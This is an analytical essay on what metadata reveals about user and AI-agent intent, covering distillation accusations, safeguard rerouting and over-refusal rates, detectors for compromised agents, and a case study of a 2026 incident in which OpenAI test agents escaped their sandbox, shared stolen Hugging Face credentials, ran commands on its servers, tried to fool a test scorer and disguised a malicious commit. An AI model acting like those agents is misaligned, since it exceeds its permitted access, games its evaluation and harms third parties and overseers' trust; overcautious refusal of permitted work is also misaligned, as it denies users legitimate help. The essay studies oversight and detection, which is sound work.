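Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public example of a company using such signals. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities this way. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

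The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that one organization ran them. Anthropic used network addresses and "request metadata" to identify the organizations. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

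The evidence of purpose came largely from the content of the prompts. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria, both of which produce useful training material. Timing also helped, because the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's public product plans, and nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

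Some of this behavior has other explanations. AI companies test their rivals' models, which also involves thousands of repetitive prompts and a quick switch to any new release. Testing might account for much of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but it is hard to see why a test would need MiniMax's 13 million. The fraudulent accounts are weak evidence of copying because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so even a programmer there who only wanted help with code would have had to hide their location.

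Anthropic said it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released only a summary and one prompt resembling those it had seen. It released no logs, did not say which metadata it used to identify the researchers, and did not estimate how often its methods identify the wrong company. Some secrecy is justified, since full disclosure would show copiers which traces to remove. Anthropic did share technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, who may be able to check more. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused and used the findings to argue for export controls.

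None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The Chinese government has since responded to similar accusations. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to NDTV. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). In September the foreign ministry called a US intelligence advisory on distillation "smears" (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

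These general denials don't address the accounts that Anthropic described in February. The argument that distillation is common concerns whether copying is wrong, not who did it. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission, so the dispute is partly about authorization, as with the bank's security tester.

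### Innocent customers behind a shared connection

Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Suppose such a reseller has 1,000 customers, one of which is copying Claude, and spreads everyone's requests across all its accounts. Every account would contain some of the copier's prompts. Anthropic can fairly close all the accounts because the reseller broke its rules, but that doesn't mean all 1,000 customers were copying Claude. The mixing also makes Anthropic's total of 16 million exchanges harder to interpret, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it left out the unrelated requests.

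Links to a banned account can make innocent people look suspicious. Suppose 400 employees share a network address, a company payment card and a nine o'clock start. If the AI company bans one of them for writing malware, each of the other 399 has three links to a banned account. All three links exist because these people have the same employer, so they are not independent evidence. A program that treats accounts as suspicious when they are linked to other suspicious accounts would extend the mistake to the employees' home accounts. VPN customers may share an address without even having an employer in common.

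Behavior that a shared connection doesn't explain would be better evidence. If a new account resumes a banned user's unfinished task within minutes, it probably belongs to the same person. Hundreds of accounts sending near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are also suspicious, though a company that gives its staff a standard prompt could produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Network addresses are no better for establishing nationality, since an address may show that someone is in Texas but not whether they are American. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

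### Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model

A company can limit what everyone gets instead of deciding whether a user is a criminal. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards because it is for general use. Small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with Fable 5. If they detect a risky cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin".

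OpenAI has used a similar method in its coding tool, Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

It is reasonable to ask a user to explain repeated flags. But if security testers and criminals trigger flags equally often, the flags can't reveal intent, just as monthly trips can't distinguish the reporter from the courier.

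Neither company has published the share of legitimate users its cybersecurity safeguards catch. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called this "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported many more false alarms in testing. The two reports don't conflict, because the 5% is a share of all sessions, including those that don't involve security work. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 sessions involve security work, and the safeguards trigger in 1,200 of those and 3,000 of the others, they trigger in 4.2% of all sessions but 60% of security sessions.

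A test of graduate-level science questions gives a rough idea of how often harmless questions set off the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the test, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so it must have refused more than a third of the questions. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%.

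Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that were eliminated were probably false alarms, but the drop alone doesn't prove this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

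The best published figure for how often safeguards miss harmful use covers only one technique. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Verified access for security professionals

Both companies let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. The companies can then rely on facts they can check, such as who the user is and whether they work in security, instead of guessing the user's intent.

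Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The program has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis. Individuals need a government photo ID, and organizations need a business registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
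- **Red Team Access** covers authorized attacks on computer systems and is for organizations only. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It also needs evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications. The target is two weeks, but high demand is causing delays.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

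These rules can exclude legitimate users. A penetration tester who works alone can get only Defense Access, however experienced they are. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked from some work that their tier allows.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, refused a request and displayed a link to the program's application form. Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the application for dual-use security work a few days later.

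OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes its program as "identity and trust-based". OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and warns that approval is not automatic. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also says that extra identification won't prevent all misuse. A qualified tester can turn to crime or have their account stolen by a criminal. But verification makes misuse riskier, because the company knows whom to hold responsible.

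### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI also infers whether ChatGPT users are under 18. Age is easier to deal with than intent because the user can prove it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. Someone who asks about algebra homework every afternoon may be a student, a parent or a teacher.

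When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it gives them the teen version, which restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults can correct a mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. After that, OpenAI stops predicting their age. Verification isn't available for every account, but adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them into the teen version.

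OpenAI's descriptions of its age-prediction system give no error rates. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be around 12 million people.

This is a miss rate, and it doesn't show how many adults end up in the teen version. Suppose ChatGPT also had 900 million adult users and misjudged 5% of them. It would wrongly restrict 45 million adults and correctly restrict 88 million minors, so about two-thirds of the restrictions would be right.

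Complaints will reveal only the adults wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT, because a 15-year-old with adult access has every reason to keep quiet. Some of those adults won't complain either. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who resent having to provide more personal information to correct OpenAI's mistake, so their refusal to verify is poor evidence that they are minors.

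### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A company that suspects a user can ask for an explanation, restrict the account, ban the user or contact the police. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if they are, and *C* the harm it would do if they are innocent. The response does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

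*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose each response by the company would prevent 100 units of harm if the user means harm. If sending a request to a weaker model harms an innocent user by 1 unit, the company needs only about a 1% probability that the user means harm to justify it. If a ban harms an innocent user by 25 units, the threshold is 20%, and if a police investigation harms them by 400, it is 80%. A more serious threat lowers the threshold, so if a report to the police might prevent 10,000 units of harm, about 4% would be enough.

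*B* should include only the harm that a milder response would not have prevented, which weakens the case for many bans. A ban may hurt an honest user with a single account, who could lose their work and have no substitute, more than a reseller with 20,000 accounts, who can replace a banned one immediately.

Asking the user first takes little effort and can produce new evidence, such as a contract for a security test. But asking also warns a criminal, who may invent an answer or move to another service, which is a good reason to restrict the account while waiting for a reply.

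The milder decisions are also the easiest to challenge.

| Decision | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic blocks a request | Apply for verified access |
| Anthropic blocks an approved security user | Ask staff to review the specific block |
| OpenAI reroutes a whole account | Verify through the access program or wait |
| Anthropic refuses verified access | Apply again after seven days |
| OpenAI puts an adult in the teen version | Prove their age |

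The review for approved users is described in an email that Anthropic (2026) sent to a program member in September. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw verified access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company has published how many of these challenges succeed. Those figures would be useful but would not give an overall error rate, because many people whose requests are wrongly blocked rephrase them or use another model instead of challenging the decision.

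A mistaken report to the police is the hardest error to correct, because the company can't undo a search of someone's home the way it can restore an account. The user may not learn of the report, or have a chance to explain, until officers arrive. However, the police can check things that the company can't, such as whether someone who asked about explosives has bought any ingredients. A report is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is grave and imminent and the company has evidence beyond account links.

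## Reading an AI agent's task and role from its traffic

An AI company can read what its users write, but someone watching an AI agent from outside may have only its metadata: which agents and tools it contacts, when, how often and how much data they exchange. Encryption doesn't hide this, because the network must have an address to deliver each message, and anyone along the route can record the message's timing and size.

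A few companies are well placed to collect such records. Dangol searched a public registry of online tools for agents and found 1,424 working addresses. Cloudflare handled the traffic for 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled 75%. Each company would see only the traffic to the tools behind its own servers.

### Recognizing a familiar workflow

To test what an observer could learn, Dangol used sample agents published for A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. The agents ran unmodified on OpenAI and Google models, and a coordinating program combined them into nine types of workflow. Each type had three versions that used different combinations of the agents' abilities. Dangol recorded 270 runs, keeping only the endpoints, timing, size and direction of the encrypted messages.

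A program trained on some of the runs identified the type of the remaining runs 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It reached the same accuracy when given just the first four-tenths of a run, but its accuracy was 37% when given the first three-tenths.

The endpoints contributed little, because all the agents worked behind the same coordinator. Giving the agents fresh addresses for each run barely changed the result. Padding the messages to standard sizes or sending them at fixed intervals reduced accuracy to about 47%, and doing both reduced it to chance.

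The program had learned to recognize particular workflows rather than their general purpose. It identified the exact version, out of 27, as often as the type, out of nine. When Dangol tested it on versions missing from its training data, accuracy fell to 18%, and it never recognized seven of the nine types.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices by contacting a document reader, a currency converter and a payments tool. An observer who has recorded this traffic many times could probably recognize the task the next time. If the company replaces the currency converter with a fraud checker, the observer may no longer know what the agent is doing. This seriously limits efforts to catch misbehavior, since an agent's first harmful act won't match any earlier recording.

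Agent traffic isn't unusually revealing either. When Dangol applied the same method to records of ordinary programs calling one another inside a large computing cluster, it identified the type of activity 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the agents on the same set of measurements. Dangol argues that agent traffic matters more because outsiders can see it and act before the task is finished. In a staged test, an observer used the opening of each workflow to decide when to race another agent for a scarce resource. The observer won the resource in essentially every valuable case, but in only 53% of them when messages were padded, about the same as by guessing.

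Traffic can also suggest an agent's role, but it is as ambiguous as phone records. Dangol's coordinator would have high centrality, and so would a program that only relayed messages and assigned no work.

### The capture ratio

An observer who can act on only a few workflows needs to pick the right ones. Dangol measures this with the capture ratio. When the observer picks as many workflows as there are targets, and every target is worth the same, it equals:

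capture ratio = (precision among the picks − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A ratio of 0 means the picks are no better than random, and 1 means they are all correct. In Dangol's test the ratio was 0.63. With nine equally common types, the base rate is 1/9, so the precision was 1/9 + 0.63 × 8/9, or about 0.67. An observer looking for one type among the 270 runs would pick 30 and get about 20 right, compared with three or four by chance. With only the first fifth of each run, the observer would get about 14 right (a ratio of 0.41).

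The precision of 0.67 happens to match the program's overall accuracy, but the two can differ widely. A program that always recognized invoice payments and guessed randomly among the other eight types for the remaining runs would, on average, classify 60 of the 270 runs correctly, or 22%, yet its capture ratio for invoice payments would be 1. How it ranks the other 240 runs doesn't affect that ratio, because the observer doesn't act on them.

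The opposite happened in another of Dangol's tests, which used six types of workflow. With padding and fresh addresses, the program still identified 37.5% of the workflows, compared with 16.7% by chance, but the capture ratio was only 0.02. The traffic still contained weak clues about many workflows, but the program could no longer pick out the most likely targets. Anyone who plans to investigate only the highest-scoring agents should measure precision among those agents, as with SKYNET's list of 500 phones.

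Recognizing a workflow's type is useful only if the type is related to what the observer wants to know. In a simulation, Dangol gradually made the value of a workflow less dependent on its type, and the capture ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.01. The same would apply to detecting harm. If fraudulent invoice payments produce the same traffic as honest ones, an observer could recognize every invoice payment and still be unable to tell which are fraudulent.

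### What the contents of a tool call add

A company that runs a tool sees more than an observer on the network does, because it has to read each request to carry it out. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a company could work out what an agent's user had asked for. Their program uses the tool's description, the parameters the agent supplies and the result the tool returns. Yao and colleagues call all three metadata, but the parameters and results are content.

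In one example, an agent asks a tool for heart-healthy foods and tells it that the user has high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The program infers that the user wants to manage these conditions through diet. The tool's name alone might have suggested that the request was about heart health, but not which conditions the user had.

The program first guesses the user's request from the tool's description, then refines the guess using the call's parameters and result. If there are several calls, it combines the guesses. Yao and colleagues tested it on artificially generated conversations, 1,043 of which involved tool calls. They used three other language models to judge whether each guess matched the user's request. These three accepted 73% to 86% of the guesses, depending on which model had made them.

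Leaving out any one of the three sources lowered these scores by 14% to 22%. Without the parameters, the program could infer that a user wanted to know the languages of "a specific country" but not that the country was Brazil.

These scores aren't comparable with Dangol's 67%, because Dangol's program had to choose one of nine types, while Yao and colleagues' program wrote a description that the judges could interpret generously. In another example, a user planning to invest in a bank asks an agent to check its finances. The program's inference that the user is considering "potential investment or lending decisions" is sensible, but it doesn't identify which of the two the user intends.

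Both studies tried to identify the task someone had assigned to the agent, not any aim of the agent's own. If an agent paying invoices sent money to the wrong account, the traffic could look exactly like that of a correct payment. The parameters would show the account number, but not whether the agent was trying to steal the money or had believed a forged invoice.

### Finding a bad agent in the message graph

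Other researchers look for agents that are faulty or under an attacker's control. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of agents as a network linked by their messages. After each round of discussion, the system converts the messages' text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. The system blocks further messages from any agent it flags.

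An agent's score therefore depends partly on its contacts, as in label propagation, but this program learns from labeled examples how much weight to give them. The program also uses what the agents write, so its results don't show how well the pattern of contacts would work alone.

Wang and colleagues turned some agents into attackers by giving them harmful instructions, false memories or compromised tools. They trained the detector on agents running one OpenAI model, then tested it on agents running other models. Its accuracy was mostly above 75% in a test with false memories, and above 80% in groups whose agents had different roles. These figures are hard to interpret without the number of attackers, because in a group of eight with one attacker, a detector that flagged nobody would be 87.5% accurate.

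After three rounds, 51% of the agents in a group of 65 were misbehaving without the system and 12% with it, although the detector had trained on groups of eight. But when Wang and colleagues attacked the tools of agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the system than without it in all four network layouts.

Later detectors reduce the need for labeled attacks. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes one that learns only from normal interactions. It can respond to a new kind of attack, but an agent may also look unusual because it has an unusual job. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses general-purpose detectors for comparison, some of which look for agents that differ from their neighbors. These could fail if most of the group is misbehaving in the same way.

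The number of agents a detector flags also affects its accuracy. The tests in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) flag the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. A fixed number makes methods easier to compare, but in a group with one attacker, at least two of the three flags would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues' detector still worked with larger groups and different layouts, but their agents took turns in rounds. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested graph-based detectors both on agents working in rounds and on agents that acted whenever their own tasks were ready. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of bad agents found, was 0.72 for agents working in rounds and 0.38 for agents acting independently of rounds. If the two shares were equal, a score of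 0.38 would mean that 62% of the flags were wrong and that the detector missed 62% of the bad agents.

Xu and colleagues explain that without rounds, messages arrive late and some agents act several times while others wait. The resulting graph can differ greatly from those the detector was trained on. Their own method instead examines activity inside each agent's language model, and scored 0.94 with rounds and 0.93 without. It needs access to the model's internals, which an outside observer wouldn't have.

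Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents escape-room puzzles with known answers, so a program could label each step as right or wrong. They tested 25 ways of detecting the errors, including graph-based ones. The methods relied heavily on labeled examples, and their performance varied with the language model behind the agents.

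This variation is a practical problem because each model makes different mistakes. GPT-5.4 failed 34% of the steps where it had to choose the next puzzle, while DeepSeek-R1 failed none. A company that switches models could therefore trigger alarms even if nobody has attacked its agents.

Errors can also spread between agents. If one agent misreads a clue, the next may solve the wrong problem and a third may enter the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues found that the errors that started such chains were among the hardest to detect, so a monitor may flag an agent that correctly followed bad information. In an attack, a monitor may likewise flag an honest agent that repeats the attacker's false claim. Blocking both agents might be justified, even though only the attacker is trying to deceive the group.

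### Posting times on Moltbook

Timing can also hint at who is directing an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon filled with posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion and hostility to humans. Many people took these as the agents' own ideas. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting times to estimate which accounts were acting on their own and which had people telling them what to post.

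The method depends on OpenClaw, the software that most of the agents used. OpenClaw has an agent check the site at set intervals, which Li took to be four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

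Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

The table applies Li's cutoffs to four invented accounts.

| Posting pattern | Coefficient of variation | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Software posts about every four hours | Under 0.1 | Autonomous |
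| Software posts every four hours for five days, with one 48-hour gap | About 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| Software wakes every four hours and makes three posts a minute apart | About 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| A person tells the agent what to post at about nine every morning | Under 0.1 | Autonomous |

Three of the four labels are wrong. Regular timing can come from a person with a routine, and irregular timing from an outage or software that posts in bursts.

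Bursts were common on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its 40-day study. It classified 99 as irregular but concluded that software was running them, because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. The busiest account acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This shows that irregular timing is poor evidence of a human, but it doesn't directly test Li's labels, because the study counted comments as well as posts and used a lower cutoff of 0.7.

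Li did not know who controlled any of the accounts, so the main check relied on a shutdown of about 44 hours after a security breach. When the site reopened, owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that irregular timing indicates human prompting, since people actively prompting their agents would notice the reopening sooner.

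But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the reopening, and explains that automated agents returned first because they needed no manual setup. The two explanations contradict each other. The shutdown was a weak test of the method if either group returning first would have supported it.

Li's other checks didn't support the labels either. Neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that these signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but it leaves the timing labels without independent confirmation.

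Timing was better at revealing coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This is good evidence that the accounts were working together. It is less clear that one person ran them all, because their comments were more varied than those of a typical account.

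Very short gaps between posts can also rule out a human typist. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software must have posted it, but a person could still have told the agent what to argue.

Li traced the first post about hostility to humans to an account with a coefficient of 0.88, in the unclear range. Such posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the fall to people no longer prompting them, but it might also reflect a change in which accounts were active. Even if a person prompted the first post, they could have meant it as a joke, a test or an attempt to cause alarm, and Li says that the intent "must be assessed through other means".

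## A test case: the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face

Li could only guess who was directing the agents on Moltbook. Much better records exist for an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later read the agents' messages and reasoning, so we can compare what the activity records revealed with what the content added.

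The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages since May in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, which erased the messages, but on July 8 agents found a new way to post messages. They also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them for the other agents. By July 11, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they kept access until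 Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or while it acts. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions,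 except where they note otherwise.

### What the activity logs showed

Hugging Face could see only the attackers' activity on its own systems. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, which included some content, such as the attackers' commands. From this log, it worked out that the attackers were AI agents, the sequence of the attack and which credentials they had touched. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still did not know which model the agents used, and it offered no motive.

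Metadata did help the two companies establish whose agents had carried out the attack. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own records. Each company's records supported the other's, which made the identification fairly secure.

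OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert had correctly identified unusual behavior, but staff misjudged its importance.

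OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be.

The message board also made metadata hard to separate from content, because the agents wrote their messages as folder names. An analyst would normally treat folder names as metadata, but anyone with a list of new folders in Artifactory could have read the messages without opening a file.

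### Using the board and joining the attack

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The link between using the board and joining the attack looks much stronger or weaker depending on which agents an analyst counts.

| Group | Agents | Joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the board | About 1,200 | About 700 | 58% |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 | Over 90% |
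| All other board users | About 670 | At most about 220 | A third or less |

The last row follows from the other two. Some of its agents had finished running before July 11, so they could not have joined the attack. Including them understates how dangerous the board was for an agent still running when the attack began. However, the 90% figure would be a poor guide to whether an agent that had glanced at the board on July 9 later joined.

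OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, and every agent that joined the attack had used the board, then 3.5% joined. Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used the board, so they could not calculate this share or determine how many other agents had attacked Hugging Face independently.

"Joined" is also a broad category. It includes agents that only searched online for Hugging Face credentials, and some may have helped briefly before returning to other work.

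Even a 90% rate allows mistakes about individuals. One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided to avoid it. Judging that agent by association would have counted it among the attackers. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks. A yes-or-no label would not distinguish it from an agent with no such limits.

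The agents that used the board also had other things in common. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Some of them might have attacked Hugging Face even without the board, because they had very hard tasks and plenty of time.

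The agents' chains of thought are better evidence than timing of how much they influenced each other. On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The agents may have copied each other, or each may have responded to the same new opportunity. In its chain of thought, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

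### Finding the coordinator

The most important early coordinator, an agent whose name began with "PHASEONE", sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, but the agent had named itself after its ExploitGym task. They discovered the mistake on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had nearly complete transcripts and could match messages to the agents that wrote them. An analyst who had only the board could have made the same mistake.

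Names on the board were unreliable because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted as another, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

The coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods, but its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11. These estimates are uncertain because they compare counts made in two different ways. The coordinator's influence also went beyond its own messages, because agents passed work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

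Even so, it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. It had mostly organized attempts to fool the test's automated scorer. Other agents led the attack once it was under way, including JAN183411, which had been the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The search for credentials had apparently begun with a request from the agent that founded the board, and another agent found the credentials.

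An analyst who ranked agents by their total number of assignments might therefore correctly identify which one organized the most work over the whole week and still pick the wrong leader for the attack. The analyst would need to know what each assignment was for, or at least look separately at the hours of the attack.

### Answer keys or the scorer

The agents clearly meant to get into Hugging Face's systems, but their reason was less obvious. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken in to obtain test solutions. This was a reasonable reading, because the agents had asked for access to restricted datasets and downloaded a private file from CyberGym, a similar test that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks.

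Wijk and colleagues found a different explanation in the messages and chains of thought. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

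They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag. Their aim makes sense only given this false belief, just as Taaffe's made sense only given his belief that he was smuggling currency. An analyst who knew how OpenAI scored the test might have ruled out the true motive because it seemed pointless.

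Some of the agents' other actions support this explanation. Several agents set up programs to report how the scorer ran after they had submitted their answers. An agent would have stopped running by then, so only the others could benefit from its program.

The investigators also had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

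| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system assigned each agent one main motive. It labeled about 60% as wanting to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' records. The two categories overlap because those records could also contain clues about the scorer, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The results support the view that the scorer was the most common main motive, but they don't rule out that the agents were also interested in answers.

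OpenAI still partly holds to its first explanation. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that most agents already had the correct flag and that beliefs about the scorer led many to keep attacking. These statements are compatible if "solution" means a working way to exploit the intended flaw, which an agent with the flag would still have needed. This reading can't explain the agents that were confident their task was impossible, because they had no reason to expect such a solution to exist.

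Metadata alone could hardly have revealed whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scorer, because either way they would have contacted the same company, used the same stolen credentials and downloaded many of the same files. The best sign that they weren't looking for answers was that they kept going after they had the flags, since someone who already has the answers has little reason to steal them. But an analyst would have had to read the messages to know that they had the flags.

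Tampering with records is equally ambiguous. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that edited their own logs were trying to fool the scorer, though the edits could look like an attempt to hide from developers. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. Labels could also mislead. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary network diagnostics, so someone reading only the titles of changes would have taken it for routine maintenance.

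### Weak points in the evidence

The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts were a skewed sample because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Nearly any group chosen this way would seem to consist mostly of attackers, and an agent that refused to take part would be less likely to appear. The sample also missed much of the attack, since the agents in it wrote only about 30% of the related messages.

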